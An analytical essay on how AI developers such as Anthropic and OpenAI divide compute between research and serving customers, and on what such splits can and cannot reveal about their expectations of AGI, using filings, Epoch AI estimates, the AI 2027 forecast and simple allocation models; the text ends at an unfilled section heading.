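# How AI companies divide compute between training, research and customers, and what the division says about when they expect AGI

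## What is being divided, and how do outsiders learn the division?

Compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have a limited amount of it at any time, which they divide between developing better models and running existing ones for outside users. The shares are a company's compute split. The split interests people who want to know when these companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though companies' own definitions differ. A company would seem to have reason to put its chips into research if it expects AGI within a few years, and into serving customers if it expects decades of ordinary business.

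Compute is measured in several units. Engineers count arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, took between 10 and 50 trillion trillion operations. Data-centre operators count electrical power, and accountants count dollars. Analysts who compare whole fleets usually count chips, and because chips differ in speed, they convert them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. OpenAI disclosed that it ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

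### One block of chips and its possible uses

Picture ten thousand chips in one data centre, and managers who can reassign them from week to week.

A company might give a block of compute to researchers for experiments. Training a model means showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, so that its outputs improve. To test an idea for a better training recipe, researchers train some small models with it and some without, then compare the results. Many such ideas fail, and customers never see the small models. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that research and experiments used most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

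Once the recipe is ready, the block can join the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Ten thousand chips would be a modest part of that run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, so outsiders have only a rough idea of what even a famous run cost.

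The remaining uses are all inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. The company can have a finished model write solutions to mathematics problems, then train the next model on the good ones. It can run an internal research agent, which is a model that works through long tasks with little supervision. The agent writes code, starts experiments and reads the results for the company's own staff. The company can also answer requests from free users, or from customers who pay a monthly subscription or a price per token (a fragment of text, often a short word). The chips do much the same work in each case, but the uses differ in who the output is for and how the company classifies the cost.

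| Use of the block | What the chips mainly do | Where the cost goes in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Training | Research and development (R&D) |
| Final training run | Training | R&D |
| Generating training data | Inference | R&D |
| Internal research agent | Inference | R&D |
| Paying customer | Inference | Cost of revenue |
| Free user | Inference | Cost of revenue, or sales and marketing |

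The first four rows are R&D compute and the last two are serving compute. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of supplying paying customers. The accounting column follows Anthropic's practice as Tom's Hardware describes it in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), except for free users, whose accounting treatment is less clear.

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its share prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, since a large training run needs thousands of them wired closely together, while inference can use scattered or older ones. But managers can change the split between workloads much faster than the total, because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The split is therefore a better guide to what managers expect now than the size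 of the fleet is, since that reflects what they expected a year or more earlier.

### Inferring a belief from an allocation

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and call the method revealed preference. A revealed belief is an expectation similarly inferred from what someone does with scarce resources, whatever they say. A farmer who spends his savings on irrigation pipes in March probably expects a dry summer.

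Observers turn to this method because executives' forecasts are what economists call cheap talk. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive described himself as "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast". He may well believe it, but the head of a company that raises money on the promise of powerful AI has reason to say so whether or not he believes it. If the forecast fails, he loses some credibility and no money.

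Giving a chip to research costs a company something if it had another use for the chip. Anthropic told investors, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A compute-constrained company has more profitable or useful work than its chips can do, so each chip it gives to research costs it the revenue it would have earned from a customer. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, using them for research costs almost nothing, so an observer can learn almost nothing from that choice.

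Scarcity alone doesn't make a choice revealing, though. The farmer may have bought his pipes because the government was subsidising them. How much an observer can infer depends on how differently the company would have acted if it had believed something else. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that six in ten companies that expect AGI soon would give two thirds of their compute to R&D, and that four in ten of the others would do the same. The ratio is 1.5, so an observer who started at even odds should raise the probability that the company expects AGI soon to only 60%. If just one in twenty of the others would do it, the ratio is 12 and the probability should rise to about 92%. So even a precise figure for the split is of limited use without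 some idea of what a company with ordinary expectations would do.

It is also not entirely clear whose belief an allocation reflects. Boards, lenders and customers with contracts all limit how managers can use chips, so an allocation combines the managers' own expectations with their guesses about what those groups will accept.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most reliable evidence is a filing with a securities regulator. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over material misstatements in such a document, and outside accountants audit its annual accounts. They don't usually audit the half-year and quarterly figures, though, and the most informative Anthropic numbers cover the first half of 2026. The cover of Anthropic's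 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and a notice that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy. Anthropic left the total of its purchase commitments and its third-quarter revenue blank, supplied both in an amendment a week later, and had filed a third amendment, the *S-1/A-3*, by 17 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the share sale on 20 November, and as a listed company it must now publish accounts every quarter.

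A filing is a reliable record of money by accounting category. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides between training, research and serving, and readers have to work out the split from those categories.

Earnings calls, in which a listed company's executives discuss the quarter with financial analysts, come next. Securities law covers false statements there too, but nobody audits the remarks, and executives choose what to leave out. The compute figures that executives give in public tend to be round numbers that are hard to interpret. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, its business of renting out computers and software. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that this half includes both chips that other companies rent for their own purposes and chips that run Google's Gemini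 models for business customers, so it doesn't show how much compute Google uses to serve its own models. OpenAI has not listed its shares and holds no earnings calls.

Leaked investor documents rank below these because nobody is publicly accountable for their accuracy, although they often contain more of what an outsider wants to know. The best-known figures for OpenAI's 2024 split come from documents the company shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists then saw. Epoch AI built its estimate on these documents but cautioned that they include projections for the last quarter of the year. It also checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue and reported losses and found them plausible.

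Anthropic's filing lets us check some earlier leaks. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected figures that had been shared with investors before the filing. They put revenue at $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and projected revenue of $10.9 billion and operating profit of $559 million for the second. Actual first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion. For the second quarter, Anthropic reported revenue of $11.56 billion and operating income of $974 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The leaked figures were close on revenue for both the finished quarter and the projected one, but the profit projection was far too low. This is only one case, but it is consistent with trusting leaked past results more than leaked projections.

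Some accurate leaks mislead because they are incomplete. Ed Zitron, quoted in OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025), obtained Anthropic's Amazon bills, which totaled $2.66 billion for 2025 through September. The growth figures in the amended filing imply total compute and infrastructure costs of about $4.4 billion for those nine months, so the bills covered roughly three fifths of the total. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 fall between categories, since they reached the public through Zitron and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, treats them as "reported, not filed", which seems right.

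Outside estimates come last, because analysts build them from the other three kinds of evidence and add assumptions. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the disclosed power capacity, assumes a mix of chip generations, and calculates how many chips that capacity could run from the power each generation needs. As a check, it divides reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices and gets a broadly similar answer. Its 90% range for the end of 2025 still runs from about 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Its range for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google shares its chips between the laboratory and everything else. These ranges are for total compute, and analysts also need leaked or filed spending figures to divide that total between R&D and serving.

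Estimates of this kind can be reasonably accurate. In May 2026, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's compute spending at around $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. Anthropic later reported compute spending of $8.95 billion for the half-year and revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies that it spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second.

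### Where the measurements go wrong

Free users are the easiest to misclassify, because a company can treat free access as a way of winning customers and book its cost under sales and marketing. Anyone who reads cost of revenue as "serving" then leaves those users out. Tom's Hardware calculates that paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that free access cost at most $640 million. Counting free access would raise the serving share to as much as 34%.

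Companies also use inference to train models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Generating the attempts is inference, but it counts as R&D. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so a company that trains on everything the model writes uses a quarter of these operations for inference. Generation takes much more chip time per operation, however, because the chips often have to wait for data from memory. If they reached 40% of peak speed in training and 5% in generation (again invented numbers), generation would take about 73% of the chip time. Inference could therefore take most of a company's compute even if serving customers didn't.

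Anthropic counts internal use, meaning inference by a company's own staff and agents, as R&D. Its accounts give one figure for agents that design experiments and employees who ask Claude to tidy a sales presentation, though only the first use helps show whether the company is trying to automate AI research. Part of R&D spending is arguably also a cost of keeping existing customers. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Such a company needs heavy R&D to maintain its sales, whatever it expects about AGI.

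The split also depends on whether it is measured in dollars, chips or power. In the third quarter Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If a company runs research on 200 chips at $1 an hour each and serves customers from 100 chips rented short-term at $2, serving takes half of its dollars but a third of its chips. Power and chip measures also differ, because newer chips do more work per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew about 9.5 times in gigawatts and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 17 times in H100-equivalents.

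Accountants can also spread the cost of compute over several years. The investor documents put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the figure; a guess of three would have tripled it. The developer's accounts also leave out some serving. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models and runs them in its own products at its own expense. Epoch AI thinks that counting this compute might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound. If a developer used half of its own compute for serving, adding outside serving equal to 25% of its total would raise the serving share from 50% to 60%.

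Finally, much contracted capacity is not yet in use. Even chips that manufacturers have sold take time to install. Epoch AI estimates sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The gap is much wider for contracts. In the amended filing, Anthropic reported commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and a compute bill of about $10 billion for the third quarter. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that a little over $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months and about half of the total after 2030.

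Before that amendment, outsiders' totals for Anthropic's commitments varied widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft, with a MarketWatch tally of up to $807 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a third figure. The tallies can combine fixed minimums with ceilings and estimates, and Anthropic can leave some of the contracts early. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. The contracts are some evidence of how much compute Anthropic expects to want, but they don't show how much of it will go to research, since the company can assign the same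 chips to research or other uses when they arrive.

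## What split would a company choose if it expected AGI soon, and if it did not?

Nobody can observe how a company would have split its compute if its managers had different expectations about AGI, so an outsider must infer it from assumptions about what compute is worth in each use.

### The argument for putting research first

The case that a company expecting AGI soon would neglect its customers rests on five premises:

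1. Compute is scarce, and managers can move it between R&D and serving.
2. The people who allocate it share one expectation, that AGI will arrive within a few years.
3. More R&D compute now brings AGI sooner, or puts the company ahead of its rivals when AGI arrives.
4. Being first is worth far more than the revenue the company earns at present.
5. The revenue it gives up would not have bought R&D compute in time to matter.

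If all five are true, the company should give nearly all of its compute to R&D. We can infer that a company which gives a large share to customers doesn't really expect AGI soon only if the other four are true. For example, a manager who thinks that AGI is three years away, and that revenue from customers will pay for getting there, has good reason to give customers compute.

Research compute matters so much in this argument because a lead in AI may compound. Once AI systems do much of the research, the company with the best systems can improve them fastest. If a lead lasted only as long as it does in most software, being first would bring a few extra months of sales, and few managers would give up an existing business for that.

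The premise about timing is demanding, because moving compute from customers to research now can greatly reduce the research compute a company can buy later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a simplified example of an AI company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers, and earns $150 billion from doing so. Moving $1 billion of compute from customers to research would cost that company $3 billion of revenue. If it would have spent all of that revenue on chips for research, it would be giving up three units of R&D compute later for one unit now. For a company that orders capacity as far ahead as Anthropic does, "later" means a year or more.

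A company that expects AGI in nine months should accept that trade, but one that expects it in four years would probably do better to serve customers for about two years, buy chips with the proceeds, and move those chips to research near the end. The argument therefore works best for a company that thinks AGI will arrive before its next large delivery of chips, which is a much stronger belief than expecting it "within a few years". A company could try to replace customer revenue with money from investors, though Amodei thinks companies without revenue couldn't raise it.

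### A forecast that assumes AGI in 2027

AI 2027 is a published scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by the end of the year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicts how the leading AI company, modeled on OpenAI, would divide its compute as this happens. Its figures are a prediction of how a company would split its compute if it expected AGI soon and was right.

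| Use | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI systems that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

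The top four rows are R&D compute, which makes up 65% of the total in 2024, 70% in 2026 and 83% at the end of 2027. Monitoring means running cheaper models that check what the main ones read and write.

Dean estimated the 2024 column from what each activity would need. OpenAI's reported costs implied that it rented about 250,000 H100s on average that year. For serving, he started from a February 2024 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Dean guessed how fast that had grown, added the text that customers send in, and arrived at about 2 trillion tokens a day, which would require about 75,000 H100s. For research by AI systems, he assumed that a thousand employees each used about 16 minutes of model time a day, which would require only about 1,000 chips.

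Dean's figure of 40% for training runs looks too high. He supports it with one large run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months. Those runs would use about 22% of a fleet averaging 250,000 chips over the year. Epoch AI's estimate that research and experiments took most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 also supports a lower figure. The error, if it is one, probably affects the division within R&D more than R&D's total share.

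Dean had no data for 2027, so he reasoned from the scenario. In it, the company has already trained its big model in 2026, so it spends 2027 refining that model instead of training another from scratch. AI systems do more and more of the research and produce more ideas than the company has compute to test, so experiments grow to 35% of the total. The share for running the AI researchers stays at 6%, because running more of them would take chips from the experiments they need. That is still enough to run about 600,000 copies, since the total is 15 million H100-equivalents. The share for serving customers shrinks because the company delays the release of its best models while it uses them internally.

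Dean calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast", and his summary puts serving at about 20% at the end of 2027, while his detailed figures put it at 13%. His estimates are still useful because few other people who take short timelines seriously have written down a number for each use.

The timing of the shift is probably its most important feature. AI 2027 projects that R&D's share of the leading company's compute will rise by only five percentage points between 2024 and 2026, then by thirteen more by the end of 2027. Someone who fully accepted this forecast would have expected the share to be about 70% in 2026, hardly more than in 2024. On this view, an outsider who watches the split will see little change until AI systems are already doing much of the research.

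The imagined company also keeps serving customers throughout. The compute it uses to serve them grows more than 25-fold, from 75,000 H100-equivalents to about 2 million, even as its share of the total falls. Dean projects revenue of $140 billion in 2027 and a compute bill of about $100 billion, so customer revenue would cover the compute. He accepts most of the argument for putting research first, but not the premise that revenue arrives too late to be useful.

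The largest change in the table is the 31-point gain for experiments, much of it at the expense of training runs. A company's accounts would not show this change, because accountants book both as R&D. Older technology companies would show the change more clearly. Dean estimates that Google and Meta used around 30% of their AI compute for AGI development in 2024, with most of the rest going to recommendation systems. He projects that the AGI share will reach 90% at Google and 80% at Meta by the end of 2027.

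### A company without products

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest real example of a company doing research without customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Its website, as quoted in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". By July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

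Sutskever explained the compute side of this plan on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion. He said SSI's research compute was "really not that small" next to that of much richer rivals. He argued that those rivals earmark much of their money for inference, need engineers and salespeople for their products, and have researchers who spend time on product features. Once all that is subtracted, he said, "the difference becomes a lot smaller".

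Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. If that is right, all the money SSI had ever raised would have covered at most 60% of one year of that spending. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure, but answered that rivals spread their compute over many lines of work. That may be true, but he was conceding that a company with customers can have more research compute than one that, like SSI in 2025, chooses to have no customers and gives all its compute to research.

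Sutskever's reasons for the plan also differ from the five premises. He doubts that research needs the largest possible amount of compute. He pointed out that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017. He wants to have no products mainly to avoid the "rat race" of the market and the compromises it forces on a company. So the founder of the company whose split best matches the argument's conclusion only partly accepts that more compute brings AGI sooner.

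Sutskever may accept more of it as the research matures. The Decoder reported that SSI at first relied mainly on Google's chips for its research. Nvidia (2026) then announced an investment in SSI and access to new chips that would raise SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever told Bloomberg, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up".

One of his remarks to Patel connects the split directly with a forecast. Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe", and gave two reasons why it might not. Timelines might turn out to be long, and he saw value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. The first reason suggests that he would be more willing to sell products if he expected a longer wait. Investors may push him towards a product sooner anyway. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language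 model* reported in August 2026 that some of them were thought to be pressing for progress towards one, and that one investor had said a first model was days away.

SSI is weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would do if they shared its founder's views. A new company has no customers, so it gives up no existing revenue by using all its compute for research. Such splits aren't rare among young laboratories either. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research-first AI companies founded over two years, fewer than 35% of which had released anything commercial. Some of them may expect AGI soon, but others are probably like drug start-ups, which spend investors' money on research for years before they have anything to sell.

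### The split for an ordinary business

A company that expects to go on selling gradually better models for decades needs compute both to serve customers, who provide its revenue, and to train new models, so that those customers don't leave for better ones. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect the best split for such a company to be near the middle.

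A company can often get equally good answers by training a model for longer or by training it less and using more compute on each answer, for instance by having the model write several answers and choosing the best. Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it over its lifetime. Suppose that the quality of the answers stays the same as long as T^a · I^b stays the same, where the exponents a and b describe how much each kind of compute contributes. The company wants to reach a given quality with the smallest total, T + I.

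If the company raises T by 1%, it can lower I by about a/b per cent and keep T^a · I^b constant. This adds 1% of T to the total and removes a/b per cent of I. If it removes more than it adds, the company should keep raising T, and if it removes less, the company should lower T instead. The total is lowest where the two amounts are equal, which is where T/I = a/b. Training's share of the total is then a/(a+b).

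If a and b are equal, the company should spend the same amount of compute on training and inference. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. It can get the same quality by spending ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on inference. It would then spend 10 units on each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

The exponents come from experiments. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured how much of one kind of compute can replace the other under several techniques, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The last column below applies the formula to some of their exchange rates.

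| Technique | Training compute | Exchanges for inference compute | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 2 orders of magnitude | 1 | 33% |
| Searching ahead in the board game Hex, at high skill | 1.6 | 1.1 | 41% |
| Pruning (deleting unimportant parameters), largest models tested | 0.7 | 1 | 59% |
| Sampling many programs and filtering them | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
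| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

The shares run from a third to two thirds. The rates behind them are from 2023 and are averaged over wide ranges, whereas the formula needs the rate at the point where a company operates. But only a very lopsided rate would change the shares much. For training to take ten times as much compute as inference, a would have to be ten times b.

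Epoch AI also made a rough check using figures for OpenAI, which was generating 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models of that time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so a training run used about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. The two numbers are close, though the check assumes one training run a year and a single model size.

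The derivation assumes that the company knows in advance how much demand its model will meet, and that it can still trade one kind of compute for the other. If a company had already used every known technique to make inference cheaper, inference could still dominate its costs. Epoch AI also leaves out the falling price of compute, which makes later inference cost less than the same amount of training today, and the possibility that memory limits inference more than training.

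A more serious limit here is that T covers only the training of the model that customers use, not the rest of R&D. Suppose that training this model, serving it over its lifetime, and the rest of R&D each use the same amount of compute. R&D then takes two thirds of the total. If training and serving still use equal amounts but training is only a fifth of R&D, the R&D share rises to 83%, which happens to be Dean's figure for a company on the verge of superintelligence.

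Growth also raises training's share of compute. Epoch AI's equal split between training and running a model applies to the model's whole life, while a company's accounts cover one year. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a model costs $1 billion to train one year and $1 billion to run the next, which is an equal split. But in the second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so training takes 91% of that year's compute. A company might grow like this because it expects AGI, or just because it expects many more customers.

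An ordinary but fast-growing AI company could therefore devote anywhere from about half to nine tenths of its compute to R&D. This range is so wide that it would be hard to detect unusual beliefs about AGI from the split.

### How far higher stakes move the split

The same mathematics can describe managers who come to believe in a larger prize. Let R be R&D compute and S serving compute, and suppose that managers value a split at a·ln(R) + b·ln(S), where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula assumes that every doubling of R&D compute adds the same value, and that every doubling of serving compute does too. The weights a and b now set how much each kind of doubling is worth. One more chip adds a/R in research and b/S in serving. Managers get the most value when these are equal, which again gives R/S = a/b and an R&D share of a/(a+b).

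With equal weights, research gets 50% of the compute. If the prospect of AGI triples the value of research, so that a is three times b, research's share rises only to 75%. If a is ten times b, the share is 91%, and managers would need to value research nineteen times as highly as serving to give it 95%.

Patel and Amodei debated whether a company that expects AGI soon should put more of its compute into research. Amodei had suggested 50% as an illustrative figure. Patel objected that if AI progress is fast and more compute speeds it up, "you should just have more than 50% and not make profit". Amodei answered that returns to research compute are logarithmic, so each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before, and going from 50% to 70% multiplies research compute by only 1.4. He therefore expected companies to spend a substantial fraction on research, "not 5%, not 95%". The formula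 suggests that Patel was right that the research share should rise, and that Amodei was right that the rise is likely to be modest. Amodei can therefore defend a middling split and still expect AGI soon.

Managers who are unsure whether AGI is near would shift the split even less. Suppose (with invented numbers) that doubling R&D compute is worth $40 billion through better products, and that doubling serving compute is also worth $40 billion, so the R&D share is 50%. Now suppose that being first to AGI is worth $2 trillion, and that doubling R&D compute raises the company's chance of being first by four percentage points if AGI is near. Managers who are certain that AGI is near would add $80 billion to the value of research, which raises the R&D share to 75%. Managers who put the probability at 30% would add $24 billion, which raises the share to about 62%.

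A company that expects AGI soon might also put less value on serving customers, since revenue that arrives after AGI is worth less in the race. If the value of research tripled and the value of serving halved, R&D would take 86% of its compute.

All this depends heavily on the questionable assumption that serving has diminishing returns. A company with a queue of customers can sell its next chip-hour for about as much as the previous one. If each unit of serving compute is worth a constant amount and research still has logarithmic returns, the best amount of R&D compute is directly proportional to a, so a company that starts at 50% should go to 100% as soon as the value of research doubles. If serving also has logarithmic returns, the best share is never 100%, because having no customers would be infinitely bad.

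The truth is probably between these two cases. Over a few weeks, returns to serving customers may be nearly constant for a company that can't meet demand. Over a few years, a company that turns away most of its customers loses contracts, reputation and the ability to raise money, so the first chips it gives to serving are worth much more than the last. A sudden, temporary shift of compute towards research would then be a better sign of changed expectations than the average split over a year.

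A company also loses little by choosing a somewhat wrong split. In the logarithmic case, a company that should be at 75% but stays at 50% does as well as one that chooses correctly but has 12% fewer chips. The loss matters, but habit or a cautious finance department could easily outweigh it.

### What an observer should conclude from 65%

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's managers expect AGI soon, then learns that about 65% of its compute goes to R&D. How much the observer's opinion should change depends on how likely a share near 65% is in each case. Based on the models above, the observer might put that probability at 50% if the managers expect AGI soon and 40% if they don't. These numbers are guesses, but a much wider gap would be hard to defend.

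In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies, 30 expect AGI soon, and half of those (15) have the 65% share. Of the 70 that don't expect AGI soon, 40% (28) also have it. So 15 of the 43 companies with that share, or about 35%, expect AGI soon. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so seeing the share raises an observer's estimate that a company expects AGI soon by about five percentage points, from 30%.

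The 0.4 is high partly because a company can reach 65% without planning to. Amodei told Patel that a company first decides how much compute to buy, and demand then largely determines how much is left for research. If his stylised company buys $100 billion of compute and plans to serve customers with half of it, but customers use only $35 billion, then 65% goes to research whatever anyone there believes about AGI.

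In Dean's forecast for 2027, the company holds back its best models and cuts customers' share of compute, although customers would pay for more. This would be stronger evidence that the company expects AGI soon. If the probability of seeing it were 0.5 for a company that expects AGI soon and 0.1 for one that expects it later, the same 30% probability that the company expects AGI soon would rise to 68%.

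## Why might a company that expects AGI soon still serve customers?

Amodei expects AGI within a few years, yet his company sells AI to millions of people. He could have good reasons for serving them. Outsiders need to know what they are, because some reasons only make the compute split harder to interpret, while others would lead a company that expects AGI soon to serve more customers than an ordinary business would.

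### Selling now to buy research compute later

Suppose a company has 10 units of compute to assign this month, where a unit is a thousand chips for a month. It can give them to researchers now, or use them to serve customers and spend the profit on 40 units of research compute that arrive 15 months later. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, each dollar of compute that Anthropic spent on paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. Fifteen months is the middle of the range for Anthropic's advance orders.

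If the managers knew when AGI would arrive, the decision would be easy. If it arrives before month 15, research is better, because it provides 10 units and the 40 from serving customers come too late. If it arrives well after that, serving customers is better, because it provides 40 units rather than 10.

Managers who don't know the date have to weigh the two cases. Let p be the probability that AGI has not arrived by month 15. Serving customers is worth 40p units of research, which is more than 10 whenever p is above 25%. So they should take the compute away from customers only if they are at least 75% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 months. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in every month until it comes, that level of confidence implies a median wait of seven and a half months or less.

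Research gains may compound, however, because a better method found this year makes next year's experiments more productive. If research done now is worth twice as much as research done a year later, 10 units used for research now are worth about 24 used 15 months later, and serving customers is still the better choice if AGI is far off. If the advantage of starting early instead doubles every six months, 10 units now are worth about 57 later, and research is the better choice even if AGI is certain to take longer than 15 months.

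We can combine the two effects in one formula. Let M be the number of later units that the company gives up for each unit it moves to research now, which is 4 in the example. Let h be the median wait for AGI and d the time in which an early start doubles in value, both in months. A later unit loses half its value for every h months of delay, because AGI may already have arrived, and half again for every d months, because of compounding. After a delay of L months it is worth 2^(−L/h − L/d) of a unit today. Setting M times this equal to 1 gives the break-even delay:

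L* = log₂(M) / (1/h + 1/d)

Serving wins if the new chips arrive sooner than L*.

| Median wait for AGI | An early start doubles in value every | Break-even delay if the company gives up 40 units | Break-even delay if it gives up 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | (no compounding) | 24 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | (no compounding) | 48 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months |
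| 24 months | 12 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 48 months | 12 months | 19.2 months | 9.6 months |

If the median wait is two years and the value of an early start doubles every year, the break-even delay is 16 months. A company that waits 15 months for chips should therefore keep serving customers, though by a margin of only one month.

The last column matters because the marginal customer probably earns the company less than the average one. A company that wanted more compute for research would first take it from free users, or from subscribers whose heavy use costs nearly as much as they pay. If those customers bring in half as much as the average, the company gives up 20 later units instead of 40, and the break-even delay halves. In four of the six rows, a company that is right to serve its best customers should still move its worst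 customers' compute to research. If M is 1 or less, research is the better use of the compute however quickly new chips arrive.

This argument assumes that profit can buy chips. Anthropic told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Anthropic may also have trouble buying from the largest suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so chips may well have limited it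 more than money did. If a company can't turn extra profit into extra chips, serving customers doesn't help its later research, and a company that expects AGI soon should move compute to research at once.

But a company can sometimes pay to shorten the delay. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes a deal that Anthropic signed in May 2026 for $1.25 billion of compute a month, with the first capacity arriving that May and June. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter. Suppose such compute costs twice as much as compute ordered in advance and arrives in two months. The profit then buys 20 units instead of 40, but two months is shorter than every break-even delay in the table, so serving customers is the better choice in all six cases. This result depends on how much compute other companies are willing to rent out at short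 notice, and it is hard to see why they would keep doing so if they also expected AGI soon.

Managers who expect AGI in two to four years would still serve customers for now, as an ordinary business would, because they can reinvest the revenue in compute. The share of compute that goes to customers therefore probably doesn't reveal whether managers expect AGI on that timescale. Those who do could even give customers a larger share, since managers who think that compute in 2029 will decide the race have more reason than others to raise revenue in 2027. A large customer share is good evidence only that managers don't expect AGI within about a year.

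### Amodei's explanation and Patel's challenge

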